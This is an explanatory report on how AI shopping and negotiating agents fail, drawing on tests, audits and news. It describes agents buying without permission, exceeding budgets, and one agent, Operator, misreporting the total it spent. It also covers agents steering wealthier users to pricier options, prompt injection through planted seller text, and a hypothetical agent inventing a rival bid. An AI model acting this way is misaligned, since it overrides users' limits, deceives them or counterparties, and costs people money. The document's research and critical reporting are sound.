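# How AI agents fail when they buy or negotiate for people

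## How buying and bargaining are handed to software

People and firms can now have software buy things, haggle or spend an advertising budget for them. The software is often an *AI agent*, a program that takes an instruction, works through a series of steps with little supervision, and changes something at the end, such as a bank balance. Most recent agents run on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The person or firm an agent acts for is its *user*. The *counterparty* is the other side of the transaction, which may be a shop, a private seller or another agent.

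Three kinds of software buy or bargain for people. A *shopping agent* chooses products and may pay for them. Someone asks for running shoes under $70, and it searches several shops, suggests a pair and orders them if the person agrees. A *negotiating agent* makes, answers and accepts offers. Someone selling a used bicycle tells it to take no less than $150, and it replies to would-be buyers until one of them agrees to a price. An *ad-buying system* chooses and pays for advertising space. A shoe shop gives it $50 a day, and whenever a person opens a web page with an empty ad slot, it decides how much to bid in an auction that ends before the page has loaded. Ad buying was automated years before shopping was, and many ad-buying systems are bidding algorithms that don't use a language model.

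### One purchase, from instruction to dispute

In November 2026, Reuters gave $200 to Muse, an assistant Meta had launched two months earlier, and asked it to buy presents for five invented relatives, to arrive by the 23rd. The agent ran into trouble at nearly every stage of the test, which Reuters described in *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026).

A purchase starts with an instruction. Muse asked who the recipients were and how much it could spend. The agent has the user's words, the answers to its questions and any preferences the service has stored. It lacks the many facts the user didn't think to mention, such as that the nephew already owns the toy.

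The agent then searches listings, reading their titles, prices, ratings, reviews and delivery dates. It may read them from the ordinary web page or through a connector, which is software that the retailer helps to build. LaMontagne's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* describes the common standard for connectors, the Model Context Protocol, which lets one agent query many outside databases in the same way. But an agent can search only the shops that allow it. Amazon blocks Muse, saying that it appears to capture and store customers' login details (Meta declined to comment on that). Muse could not scan Target's site at all, and Walmart's login requirement narrowed its choice of educational toys. United Airlines forbids outside agents from booking flights, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. An agent therefore searches a smaller market than its user could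 search by hand, and the user may not notice.

In the comparison stage, the agent ranks what it has found. For athletic shoes, Muse set itself a $60 limit to protect the overall budget, then offered only Skechers. It offered Nike and Adidas after the tester told it to raise the limit, although both brands sell plenty of shoes below $60.

Who built the agent matters at this stage too. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a research paper cited by LaMontagne, contrasts the "bowling-shoe" agent, which a shop or platform lends to its customers, with the agent that users bring themselves. A shop or platform that lends out an agent has a reason to make it rank products in ways that favour its own sales. A user's own agent acts for the user, but somebody has to set it up and pay for it, and it may not work in every shop. Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, warns in LaMontagne's article that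 AI platforms can take money for product placements without having to tell the shopper.

Next, someone has to choose what to buy. Muse showed the tester its suggestions and asked for approval before buying. Approval is a real check on the proposed item but a much weaker check on the ranking, because the person approving sees only the shoes the agent suggested and not the ones it passed over.

Giving an agent a card number would be unsafe, so payment firms issue a *token*, a stand-in for one payment method that the user has confirmed. A payment mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user allowed, can accompany it. Muse failed 11 times to complete a purchase. It tried three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from the cosmetics chain Ulta, a Meta partner, then bought from Sephora instead. Ulta attributed some of the failures to its automated security protections, while Meta said it was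 inaccurate to say that Ulta was blocking Muse. Muse completed five purchases, including a pillow for $32.64, headphones for $33.73 and Nike sneakers for $68, and stayed within the $200 limit.

Once an order is placed, an agent can do little more than read and relay status messages. Two of the five presents arrived on time, two came a day late, and the fifth had still not arrived when Reuters published on 30 November.

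The last stage is any dispute over the purchase, and how to handle one is mostly unsettled. *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a June panel of people from the industry who saw no agreement on fraud, refunds or returns. Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya told the panel that companies were negotiating liability one contract at a time. Matt Maher, who runs a technology research firm, said that if an agent bought him an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would complain to the Gap and expect his money back, whatever the terms and conditions said. Target, by contrast, has since changed its terms to treat whatever an agent buys for a shopper as authorised by that shopper, Digiday reports.

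### Agents that recommend and agents that pay

Most AI shopping in late 2026 stops before payment, with the tool recommending a product or linking to it and a person paying. A tool that also pays can lose the user's money without anyone checking the purchase. The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways* explains that the fraud-prevention firm Riskified groups the assistants that shops run on their own sites, such as Walmart's Sparky and Ask Macy's, with the tools that recommend, because customers still approve the final purchase. Assistants such as Muse work across shops and may make the purchase themselves. Even with these, most people use AI to find products and track deals and then click "buy" themselves, according to the independent analyst Andrew Lipsman in Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026).

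Published figures for AI shopping differ widely, mainly because some count every sale that AI influences and others count only sales that an agent completes. The software company Salesforce expected AI and agents to influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week ending on Cyber Monday, about a fifth of the total. That presumably includes shoppers who ask a chatbot about headphones and then buy a pair themselves. The research firm eMarketer, which counts only completed agent sales, forecasts $1.44 billion in the United States for the whole of 2026, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). The first figure is global and the second American, but geography cannot explain most of a fiftyfold gap, especially when the larger figure covers one week and the smaller a full year.

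One shopper in five now starts a search in an AI tool, but only about 8% have let an agent buy something, Salesforce's Caila Schwartz said in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. A report by the payments company Global Payments found that 39% of shoppers in China had bought through an agent. In a survey by the identity company Okta, 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase they hadn't reviewed, and 67% said they were unlikely to, Digiday reports.

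Some people have tried an agent once, but agents still place few orders. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). The share is much smaller at Uber, where agents placed four rides and 500 meal orders out of roughly 320 million in the company's busiest week of October, or about one in 635,000, according to etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026). Uber's chief executive said that booking a ride in the app takes only 50 seconds, so an agent can save almost no time.

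Purchases by AI agents are growing, though less steeply than some headlines suggest. In June, Kahn's panel said completed purchases were hard to arrange at all. By October about 200 agents ran on Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, according to Konrad (2026), in *Data*, and in November OpenAI launched a wallet for ChatGPT. On Black Friday agents spent 95% more through Link than on the Friday before. Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* compares Stripe's data with Adobe's, which show that all American online retail spending more than tripled between the same two Fridays, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion. If Link is typical, the agents' share of spending fell on their record day.

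Nobody has a good count of purchases made by agents, and vendors' figures are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Bain's two percentages imply that an agent's order is about half the size of an average one. The fraud-prevention firm Forter reports the opposite from its own network, with $221 for an agent's order and $98 for a person's. Both could be true of different shops and countries. The evidence supports little more than the claim that agents pay for well under 1% of online purchases.

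### What the user values and what the agent sees

The same simple model describes agents that shop, negotiate or buy advertising. The user allows the agent a set A of options, which are products for a shopping agent, possible deals for a negotiating agent and advertising slots for an ad-buying system. Each option x is worth V(x) to the user, but the agent cannot observe V(x). It observes a *signal* S(x), a measurable quantity such as a price, a rating, a click count or a profit, and picks the option in A with the highest S(x).

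The signal for an option x is S(x) = V(x) + e(x), where V(x) is the option's value and e(x) is the error. Choosing the option with the highest S favors high error as well as high value. When honest options differ little in value, as competing products often do, the error determines which one is chosen.

In a simple example, ten listings offer the same kind of headphones. Nine are honest, with ratings between 4.0 and 4.5. The tenth is for a worthless pair and has a forged rating of 4.9. A shopper who picks at random buys the worthless pair one time in ten, while an agent that maximises the rating buys it every time. The example assumes that the honest ratings are evenly spaced and that an honest pair is worth $10 per star, or between $40 and $45.

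| How the buyer picks | Chance of the forgery | Average worth with the forgery present | Average worth with only the nine honest listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all listings | 10% | $38.25 | $42.50 |
| At random from the five top-rated | 20% | $35.25 | $43.75 |
| At random from the two top-rated | 50% | $22.50 | $44.69 |
| Always the top-rated | 100% | $0 | $45.00 |

With honest ratings, strict selection gains the user $2.50 over picking blindly. One forged rating turns that gain into a loss of $38.25. The forged rating was 4.9, but any rating above 4.5 would have worked.

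When an agent picks the top-rated listing, searching more widely makes it more likely to choose one with a forged rating. Suppose one listing in a hundred has a forged rating that beats every honest one. A random pick has a 1% chance of being a forgery, however long the list. The top-rated of n listings is a forgery with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten listings and 63% for a hundred. The ability to read a hundred listings without getting tired, supposedly the agent's great advantage over a person, therefore increases this risk.

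Honest errors in ratings do much less harm than forged ratings. If the errors are random and about the same size for every listing, the top-rated listing is still the best bet, though it will tend to be slightly worse than its rating suggests because a listing that ranks first among many has probably had some luck. A forger inflates the rating of the worst listing the most, which makes the top-rated listing the worst choice.

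The model is crude in two ways. People do not shop at random, and many also sort by rating, so the random shopper is only a baseline. A language model weighs price, reviews and wording together instead of maximising a single number, and it may well discount a rating that looks too good. In that case S(x) stands for the resulting overall ranking, and the question is how easily a seller can raise it.

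This problem is an example of *Goodhart's law*, under which a measure that tracks something well tends to track it worse once people use it as a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Selection alone produces some of the effect, as the table shows, and sellers who adapt produce the rest. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, cited by Digiday, 39% of senior marketing leaders had already tailored product information, prices or offers to decisions by machines. Most of that work is surely legitimate, but sellers are still changing the signals because agents read them.

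*Specification gaming* is a narrower term for scoring well on the stated signal in a way that defeats what the user wanted. Suppose the bicycle seller's agent is scored by the number of deals it closes and has no minimum price. It can get a perfect score by accepting the first offer every time, however low.

Other failures look similar from outside. An agent that reads $68 as $6.80 has made a mistake, and it does badly by both its own signal and the user's wishes. An agent that obeys a user's order to post fake reviews has done what the user wanted, and the fault is in the order. The agent that buys the item with the forged 4.9 rating has been deceived, because somebody falsified the signal before the agent read it. The bicycle case differs from these because the score itself is the wrong one to use, even though nobody lies, misreads anything or asks for harm.

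### Kinds of failure, by cause

Sorting failures by cause is more useful than sorting them by trade, because the cause determines which remedies might work. A single bad purchase can have several causes.

- The agent may read an honest signal poorly, or attend to the wrong one. Muse's shoe suggestions fit here. So does a test by Visa in which 22 agents each made 15 purchases, of a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% ended in a product that suited the user's needs, according to iProUP.
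- It may exceed its permission and pick something outside A. The thing it buys can be excellent value. A user who allowed $60 for shoes and finds a charge for $68 has a complaint even if she loves the shoes.
- Somebody may forge the signal. Fake ratings do this, as do bots that click on advertisements. Prompt injection does it with words: a seller plants text where the agent will read it, and the agent treats the text as an instruction.
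- It may bargain weakly. If the bicycle's seller would take $150 and a buyer would pay $200, there is a surplus of $50 for the deal to divide. An agent that accepts $155 has kept within its permission and believed nothing false, and it has given away $45 of the $50.
- It may harm other people in pursuit of the signal. A negotiating agent that invents a rival bid to get $195 for the bicycle has served its user well by every number the user sees, and the buyer pays for it.

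## Choosing the wrong product

An agent makes a *choice error* when it buys something the user would rank below another available option, even though nobody has lied and the agent has stayed within its permissions.

These errors are hard to study because an experimenter can't tell which mousepad is right for a stranger. Some experimenters therefore offer a set of products with a single correct choice, such as eight identical mousepads of which one costs a dollar less. Others keep the products fixed, change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order on the page, and measure how the choices change. If an agent buys kettle A whenever A comes first and kettle B whenever B comes first, one of those purchases is a mistake unless the user likes both equally. The experimenter can conclude this without knowing which kettle is better. Random shuffling also separates influences that occur together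 in a real shop, where the product at the top often has the most reviews.

### A mock shop with eight products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests how AI agents choose products in a mock online shop called ACES. The agent takes a screenshot of eight products, shown in two rows of four, and puts one in the cart. It can't open individual product pages, so it has to choose from the screenshot alone. The products come from real Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. In the prompt, the agent is asked to find a good product of a given kind for someone who has no particular requirements and would like something that suits a typical person. The main experiments used three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and some tests added older ones.

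The researchers first tested whether the agents could follow simple instructions to stay within a budget or buy a particular colour or brand. The newer models almost never failed.

Agents did worse when the right choice was obvious but nobody had spelled it out. In these tests, all the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. An agent choosing at random from eight listings would miss the better one 87.5% of the time. When one listing was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in more than 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 still missed a slightly lower price about 9% of the time. When one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher, failure rates varied even more, from 0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 71.7% for GPT-4o. Failures became rarer as the differences in price or rating grew.

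These mistakes cost the user little money, such as 30 cents for missing a 1% discount on a $30 lamp. They matter mostly because they show that when listings are similar, something other than price and rating determines which one the agent buys.

### Where a product sits on the page

To find out what else was deciding, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 random versions of the shelf for each category. They shuffled the eight products, changed the prices, ratings and review counts a little, and scattered labels such as "Sponsored" at random. They then fitted a *conditional logit model*, a standard tool for studying choices. It gives each listing j a score U that adds up the contributions of its position, labels, price, rating, reviews and the product itself. The chance that the agent picks the listing is

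P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score. Since exp(1.224) is about 3.4, the agent is 3.4 times as likely to buy a product in the top row as the same product directly below. The ratio is 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect of the column varies by model. The table shows each slot's chance of being chosen, calculated from the published coefficients for eight identical products. If position had no effect, each slot's chance would be 12.5%.

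| Slot | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

GPT-4.1 chooses products in the top left corner far more often than products in any other position, while Claude Sonnet 4 chooses them slightly less often than average.

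Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference. Agents given a plain ranked list of product data, with no images, still showed strong position effects, which again differed from model to model. So the way models process screenshots can't be the only cause, and agents that shop through connectors are probably affected too.

Some older agents favour certain positions partly because they stop looking early. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, tested agents on a copy of an Austrian news site and found that they never scrolled past two screens. When identical advertisements appeared on the left and right of the page, the agents clicked only the left one, as if they read from the top left and stopped at the first acceptable option. But stopping early can't fully explain the results in ACES, where all eight products fit in one screenshot and Claude Sonnet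 4 prefers the middle columns.

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle for $30, with one listing directly above the other, and a million people each send Claude Sonnet 4 to buy one. The upper shop gets about 773,000 orders, worth $23.2 million, and the lower shop gets about 227,000, worth $6.8 million. The buyers lose nothing because the kettles are the same, but the lower shop takes in $8.2 million less than it would from an even split.

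If the lower kettle is better, buyers lose too. Suppose agents would choose it 60% of the time if both kettles had equally good slots. In the lower slot its share drops to 31%, so about 290,000 people get the worse kettle because the better one was listed lower. A shop could spread the advantage of the higher slot evenly between sellers by shuffling the listings for each visitor, but some users would still get the worse kettle.

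### One model, millions of shoppers

Human shoppers have habits too, but their habits differ and partly cancel out. A million agents running on one model share the same habit, and it can change for all of them on the same day. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row, and sales in the mock shop shifted substantially between products. A seller could lose orders after such a change without having done anything differently, and would have no obvious way to find out why.

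Models also tend to pick certain products over others. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of its fitness-watch purchases, compared with about 25% for the other two models. Some staplers, including those from Amazon Basics and Arrow, never sold. One of those staplers would presumably have suited some people best, and an agent that never picks them chooses the wrong product for all of those people.

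These results come from a mock shop, but assistants' picks affect real shops too. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) looked at shoppers who had not visited a store in the past week. Their visits to the product an assistant had named, counted within a day of the answer, rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers. That is about a hundredfold increase, though the number of visits is still small. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a vendor.

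For now, most people check what an AI assistant recommends. In a survey by the verification company Product.ai, 86% of shoppers who had used an assistant for product research compared its recommendation with another source before buying, according to NerdWallet's *What AI Can (and Can't) Do for Your Shopping*.

### Labels and wording

In ACES, agents were less likely to buy a product marked "Sponsored" and more likely to buy one with an "Overall Pick" endorsement, all else equal. The researchers placed the labels at random, so neither label carried information about the product.

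Calling this irrational would be too harsh, because the agent could not have known that the labels were random. In a real shop, an endorsement may well reflect good sales or few returns, and many sensible people skip sponsored results. But the agent trusts the shop's labels without checking them, so whoever assigns the labels can influence what sells.

Sellers can also sway agents' choices by rewriting product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI agent use data on competitors' sales to improve one product's description, without changing the product. A single round of rewriting raised the product's market share significantly in 25% of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. With eight products, the average share is 12.5%, so the gain equals between a fifth and a half of an average product's sales.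 However, a clearer description sometimes helps the buyer too.

### Paid content that arrives through the agent's tools

On a web page, a person sees an advertisement and its label together. An agent that uses a connector instead sends a query to a server, which returns a list of results as text. The server's operator can put a paid item in that list or attach a link that earns a commission. The model then writes an answer using this text and everything else it has read. Even if the server labels an item "sponsored", the model can leave the label out, and the user can't tell from the answer that the item was an advertisement.

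In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched for such advertisements in November 2026. They collected 332,130 public addresses of servers that use the Model Context Protocol, of which 101,363 responded and listed their tools. They then sent test queries to tools that only read data, and had language models check anything that looked like an advertisement. Only 579 of the responding servers (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned advertisements in their results. Of 122,656 connector packages that people install on their own computers, only 52 contained advertisements.

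The researchers identified 173 advertising networks that target agents, but the operators of about half of the 226 servers had inserted the advertisements themselves. Most of these were affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission when somebody buys. They appeared on 97 servers, and sponsored items that the operator had added to the results appeared on only nine. The sponsored items are the bigger worry for choice errors because they change what the agent has to choose from, whereas a commission link can be attached to a product that the search would have returned anyway.

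Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements that the researchers examined carried an explicit sponsored label. The researchers also checked whether each advertisement named the advertiser, explained why it appeared, stated the commercial relationship and stood apart from the ordinary results. They found that 42.2% had no label and met none of these other criteria. Nearly two thirds of the links hid their destination.

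The servers did more to match the advertisement to the query. Pouryousef and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of advertisements as the number of advertisements in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Repeating a query gave an overlap of 0.938. The overlap fell by 0.42 when the topic changed, and by 0.40 when only the intent changed, for example when the query became a request to buy the item online. Each tool's labelling stayed the same throughout.

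This fits badly with the agents' tendency to avoid sponsored products. Labeling a paid item as sponsored makes the agent less likely to pick it, so operators have an incentive not to label it.

The penalty also depends on whom the agent works for. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma in which the penalty weakened when the agent's standing instructions named a booking platform as its employer. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 models on flight booking when the platform's interests conflicted with the user's. Fifteen of them favoured a more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time, according to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026).

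It is unclear how much of this reaches shoppers today. *Ads for Agents* counts servers, not traffic, so one busy shopping server could matter more than thousands of idle ones. Another 159,724 addresses were behind a login. The paper also measures only what servers return, so it doesn't show that any user bought something different. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that each paid item carry its label, the advertiser, the reason for the choice and the link's destination, in a form the user's app can display regardless of what the model writes. That would address missing labels in the answer if operators fill in the fields truthfully.

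### What the user leaves unsaid

Agents also make errors when they have to fill gaps in an instruction. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* describes a test in which three Claude models received the same 20 products and only the search words as a request. The three models did not all favour the same product in any of six searches. For "coffee beans", Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 leaned towards the dark roast with the most reviews. Opus 5 chose a medium roast 48 times out of 50, on the grounds that it was the safest choice for most people.

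A request for "coffee beans" allows either a medium or a dark roast, but coffee drinkers usually know which they like. A model that sends almost everyone a medium roast will disappoint those who wanted dark, who could have avoided this by adding "dark" to the request.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, found that the same assistant could recommend different products when a request was repeated. ChatGPT nevertheless stated a preference in the first person in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Shoppers who see a recommendation phrased as a personal preference may not realize that asking again could change it.

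The same audit found that a consumer app can behave quite differently from the same company's API, the interface meant for programmers. The websites displayed as sources in the app and through the API overlapped by an average of only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Researchers often query models through the API, so the results of laboratory tests may not apply to the app.

Agents sometimes fill gaps in a request using what they know about the user's money. Aman Priyanshu of Cisco and colleagues ran 325,000 tests in which 13 models shopped for flights, health insurance and graduate programmes on behalf of 32 fictional people. The requests were identical and the prices fixed. Eight of the 13 models systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users, according to Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals*. The News International's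 *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the widest gap, at $198 per flight and $284 a month for insurance.

The agents didn't need a bank statement for this. Rzeczpospolita's *I ty, Brutusie?* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed a gap of $248 on flights when it could read only two emails, compared with $59 when it could read the whole inbox. This is probably because agents tended to open the financial emails first, so a small sample was mostly about money. Hiding the financial information largely closed the gap, but hiding the user's job did not reliably reduce it and sometimes made it larger.

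Whether choosing a more expensive flight is an error depends on the traveller. Someone with plenty of money may be glad to pay $198 more for a better departure time. The study did not measure whether users ended up worse off. It used invented people and inventories from one American location, and it has not been peer reviewed. OpenAI says that the version of ChatGPT in the test differs from its consumer shopping product.

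An agent may also fail to look up information it needs. Wadi and Ma tested this with coffee sold in packages of different sizes. The best deal was the lowest price per weight, and the agent had to request each piece of information separately. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* reports that, across eight models, agents found the lowest unit price in 89% of sessions when the goal was vague and information was free. A simulated charge of $10 per request cut that to 29%, because the agents often didn't request the package weight. When the goal named price per weight, they found the lowest unit price in 94% of sessions with free information and 83% with the charge.

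The drop to 29% is less bad than it sounds, because the weight of a bag of coffee isn't worth paying $10 to learn, and an agent that doesn't ask is arguably behaving well. The more useful result is that agents given a precise instruction kept looking even when it was expensive.

### Are people any better, and are newer models?

People also click on the first result and are swayed by badges, so a biased agent could still be no worse than its user. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues compared agents with people on a realistic shopping site where they could change the order, price, rating and persuasive messages. Agents were far more susceptible than people to all of these changes, according to the project's MIT Media Lab page.

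Part of that result reflects well on the agents, since a shopper who reacts more strongly to a lower price or a better rating may simply be paying more attention. Reacting more strongly to the order of the list or to a line of persuasive text is harder to defend. The comparison is also evidence against the idea that agents have inherited human habits at the same strength.

The other defence is that newer models make fewer errors, which is true of some errors. By 2025, models almost always followed a stated budget, colour or brand. GPT-4o missed a rating advantage of 0.1 stars 71.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1 missed it about 15% of the time. These cases have a correct answer that anyone can check, and developers find this kind of task the easiest to train models on.

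Position effects, by contrast, have persisted in at least some of the newest models. The Gemini update reversed which row the model preferred but did not remove the preference. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* tested nine models from late 2026 on shelves of ten listings in shuffled order. The models bought one suspiciously generous offer 65% of the time when it came first and 34% of the time when it came anywhere else. These figures are pooled across models, and Claude Opus never bought the offer, so they don't show whether Opus has a position preference.

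The evidence on labels is harder to interpret. With the suspicious offer removed, agents chose the listing with 4.9 stars in 78% of 2,915 purchases. They chose a listing with an award 25 times and one with a crossed-out higher price once. Newer models may be less influenced by badges than the models in ACES were, or they may be equally influenced but give more weight to a better rating.

In Priyanshu's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest wealth gap when the user stated no preference about price, but its gap shrank to $20 when the user asked for the cheapest flight. GPT-5's gap on that request was $21. Given the same request, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to the wealthy and $128 to the poor, although "cheapest" leaves little to interpret. Most of the models kept to a hard limit, such as "under $200", though Gemini sometimes had trouble with it.

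## Buying without permission

An agent can choose a product well without having permission to buy it. To judge such a purchase, it helps to distinguish four things that people easily confuse.

- *Preference* is what the user likes.
- A *request* is what the user has asked the agent to do.
- *Permission* is what the user has allowed the agent to do.
- *Ability* is what the agent can do with the accounts, cards and passwords it holds.

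Suppose a woman loves a pair of boots and asks her agent to find the lowest price. The shop has her card on file, so the agent could buy them, but she has only given it permission to search. If it buys them anyway, she may keep the boots and still be right to complain, perhaps because she needed the money for rent that week.

According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, American law presumes that consumers who hand over their login details have authorised the transfers that follow from their bank accounts, even ones they never intended.

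### A dozen eggs for $31.43

The best-documented case is a small one. In February 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler was testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that operates a web browser for its user. According to his Washington Post article *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged it in to his grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved there.

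Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead it switched to Instacart and, while he was away from his computer, bought a dozen for $13.19. A $3 tip and fees for delivery, priority, service and a bag brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from his credit card app. Operator reported it afterwards, but gave the total as $19.68.

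Fowler had asked Operator to search, and beyond that had only allowed it to fill a basket at Mercato to see a price. It had no permission to buy eggs, even a dozen for $4. The eggs it bought also weren't cheap, so the purchase went against his preference.

OpenAI's rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase. The company told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI also said it was examining why Operator occasionally failed to ask. The saved card evidently worked whether or not Operator asked, so the safeguard depended on Operator itself. AARP reports that OpenAI has since said ChatGPT will ask for permission before making a purchase.

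### When permission is unclear

Fowler's case is easy to judge because he said "find", whereas "get" can include permission to buy, as when someone asks an assistant to get milk. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco startup, told an agent to secure him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him a slot for $30,000, which he couldn't afford, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, which cites the New York Times. Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, the company behind the agent, told CBS that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions, and that Tasklet doesn't recommend using agents for shopping.

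When a user asks an agent to "get" something, the agent can sensibly assume it may spend roughly what the user would expect the thing to cost. That allows it to buy milk, but many speakers would expect a speaking slot to be free, so the agent should have taken Heyneman's request as permission only to look for a slot and discuss terms. Even if his instructions did conflict, the agent clearly should have asked which one he meant before committing him to $30,000.

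A budget limits what an agent can spend, but it doesn't settle everything the agent may buy or agree to. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent could choose the airline, accept a nonrefundable fare and add travel insurance, all within the budget. The shopper has surely left the choice of airline to the agent, because an agent that couldn't make such choices would be of little use. Insurance is different because it adds something the shopper never mentioned.

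People disagree about whether they want such extras. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. The agent proposed $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, neither of which the task called for. Of the 34 participants who had to approve every action, 12 accepted the insurance and 11 the lounge pass. An agent that bought either one because it seemed useful would have gone against the decision of about two-thirds of these participants.

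An agent can also exceed its permission when a price rises at checkout. A proposal for a payments test, Manifund's *delegated ai payment safety benchmark*, lists an item that is under the price cap until the shop adds shipping and tax, and a $1 trial that turns into a subscription. Someone who says "under $70" nearly always means the total they will pay, so an agent may have permission to buy a lamp at $66 but not once the total reaches $74.

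In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues at Wajo AI tested the company's assistant, Fo, against other agents in a simulated world of shops and other businesses. GLM 5.3 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, given only basic instructions, each spent more than the user had approved in 3 of 9 runs. In the typical failure, shipping pushed the total over budget and the agent paid anyway, then reported the excess afterwards. Fo never overspent in its nine runs. Each agent's nine runs were three tasks repeated three times, so a single task may account for all the overspending. Results were better in *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), where GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each failed only one of 80 payment tasks and made no budget errors.

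With a standing order, the user's needs can change while the permission stays the same. Parents tell an agent to keep them stocked with size 3 nappies, and four months later the baby wears size 4. The agent still has a valid request, permission and a working card, so a check that only compares purchases with permissions would pass every new pack, even though the packs are useless. Donald Kossmann of the payments company Chargebacks911 calls this problem "intent drift" in Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, and recommends permissions that expire.

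Two instructions can also conflict. A user might tell the agent in January to ask before spending more than $50, then in March tell it to buy her brother a nice present and not to bother her about it. She may have meant to lift the limit, or she may have forgotten it. The software Yan built for applying users' rules follows the most restrictive rule that matches, so the agent would ask her. That is a good default for payments, because answering an unnecessary question takes her a minute, while an unwanted present could waste $200. The agent would not need to ask if she had said "up to $200 this time".

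### Where shoppers draw the line

Most research on shopping agents measures whether they pick something the user would like. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, measured how far people would let an agent go with a product it had already picked. All three work for ZOZO Research in Tokyo.

The researchers use two functions. Fit, φ(p, u), measures, from 0 to 1, how well product p suits user u. Permission, π(p, e, u), is the furthest step the agent may take without asking, given the evidence e about this purchase. The evidence has four parts: whether the product information settles the shopper's main concern (which they call *warrant*), whether the purchase can be undone, how the price compares with the shopper's limit, and whether there is time pressure. If a shop makes a pair of boots final sale, their fit stays the same, but the agent may have less permission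 to buy them.

The researchers built ten fashion profiles and five hotel profiles from real Amazon and Booking.com reviews that complained about things like tight shoes or noisy rooms. For each profile they wrote a case in which everything favoured buying: the style suited the shopper, the reviews settled the concern, the shop accepted returns, the price was normal and there was plenty of stock. They then wrote 17 variations of each case, changing one factor or several at once, for a total of 270 cases. Fifteen people played the shopper and chose the most they would let the agent do: not buy, confirm first or buy automatically. They gave 1,110 answers.

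Even when everything favoured buying, people allowed an automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 answers. In another 33 they wanted the agent to confirm first, and in four they ruled out buying. This fits a survey of 25,590 people that Shimizu and colleagues cite, in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

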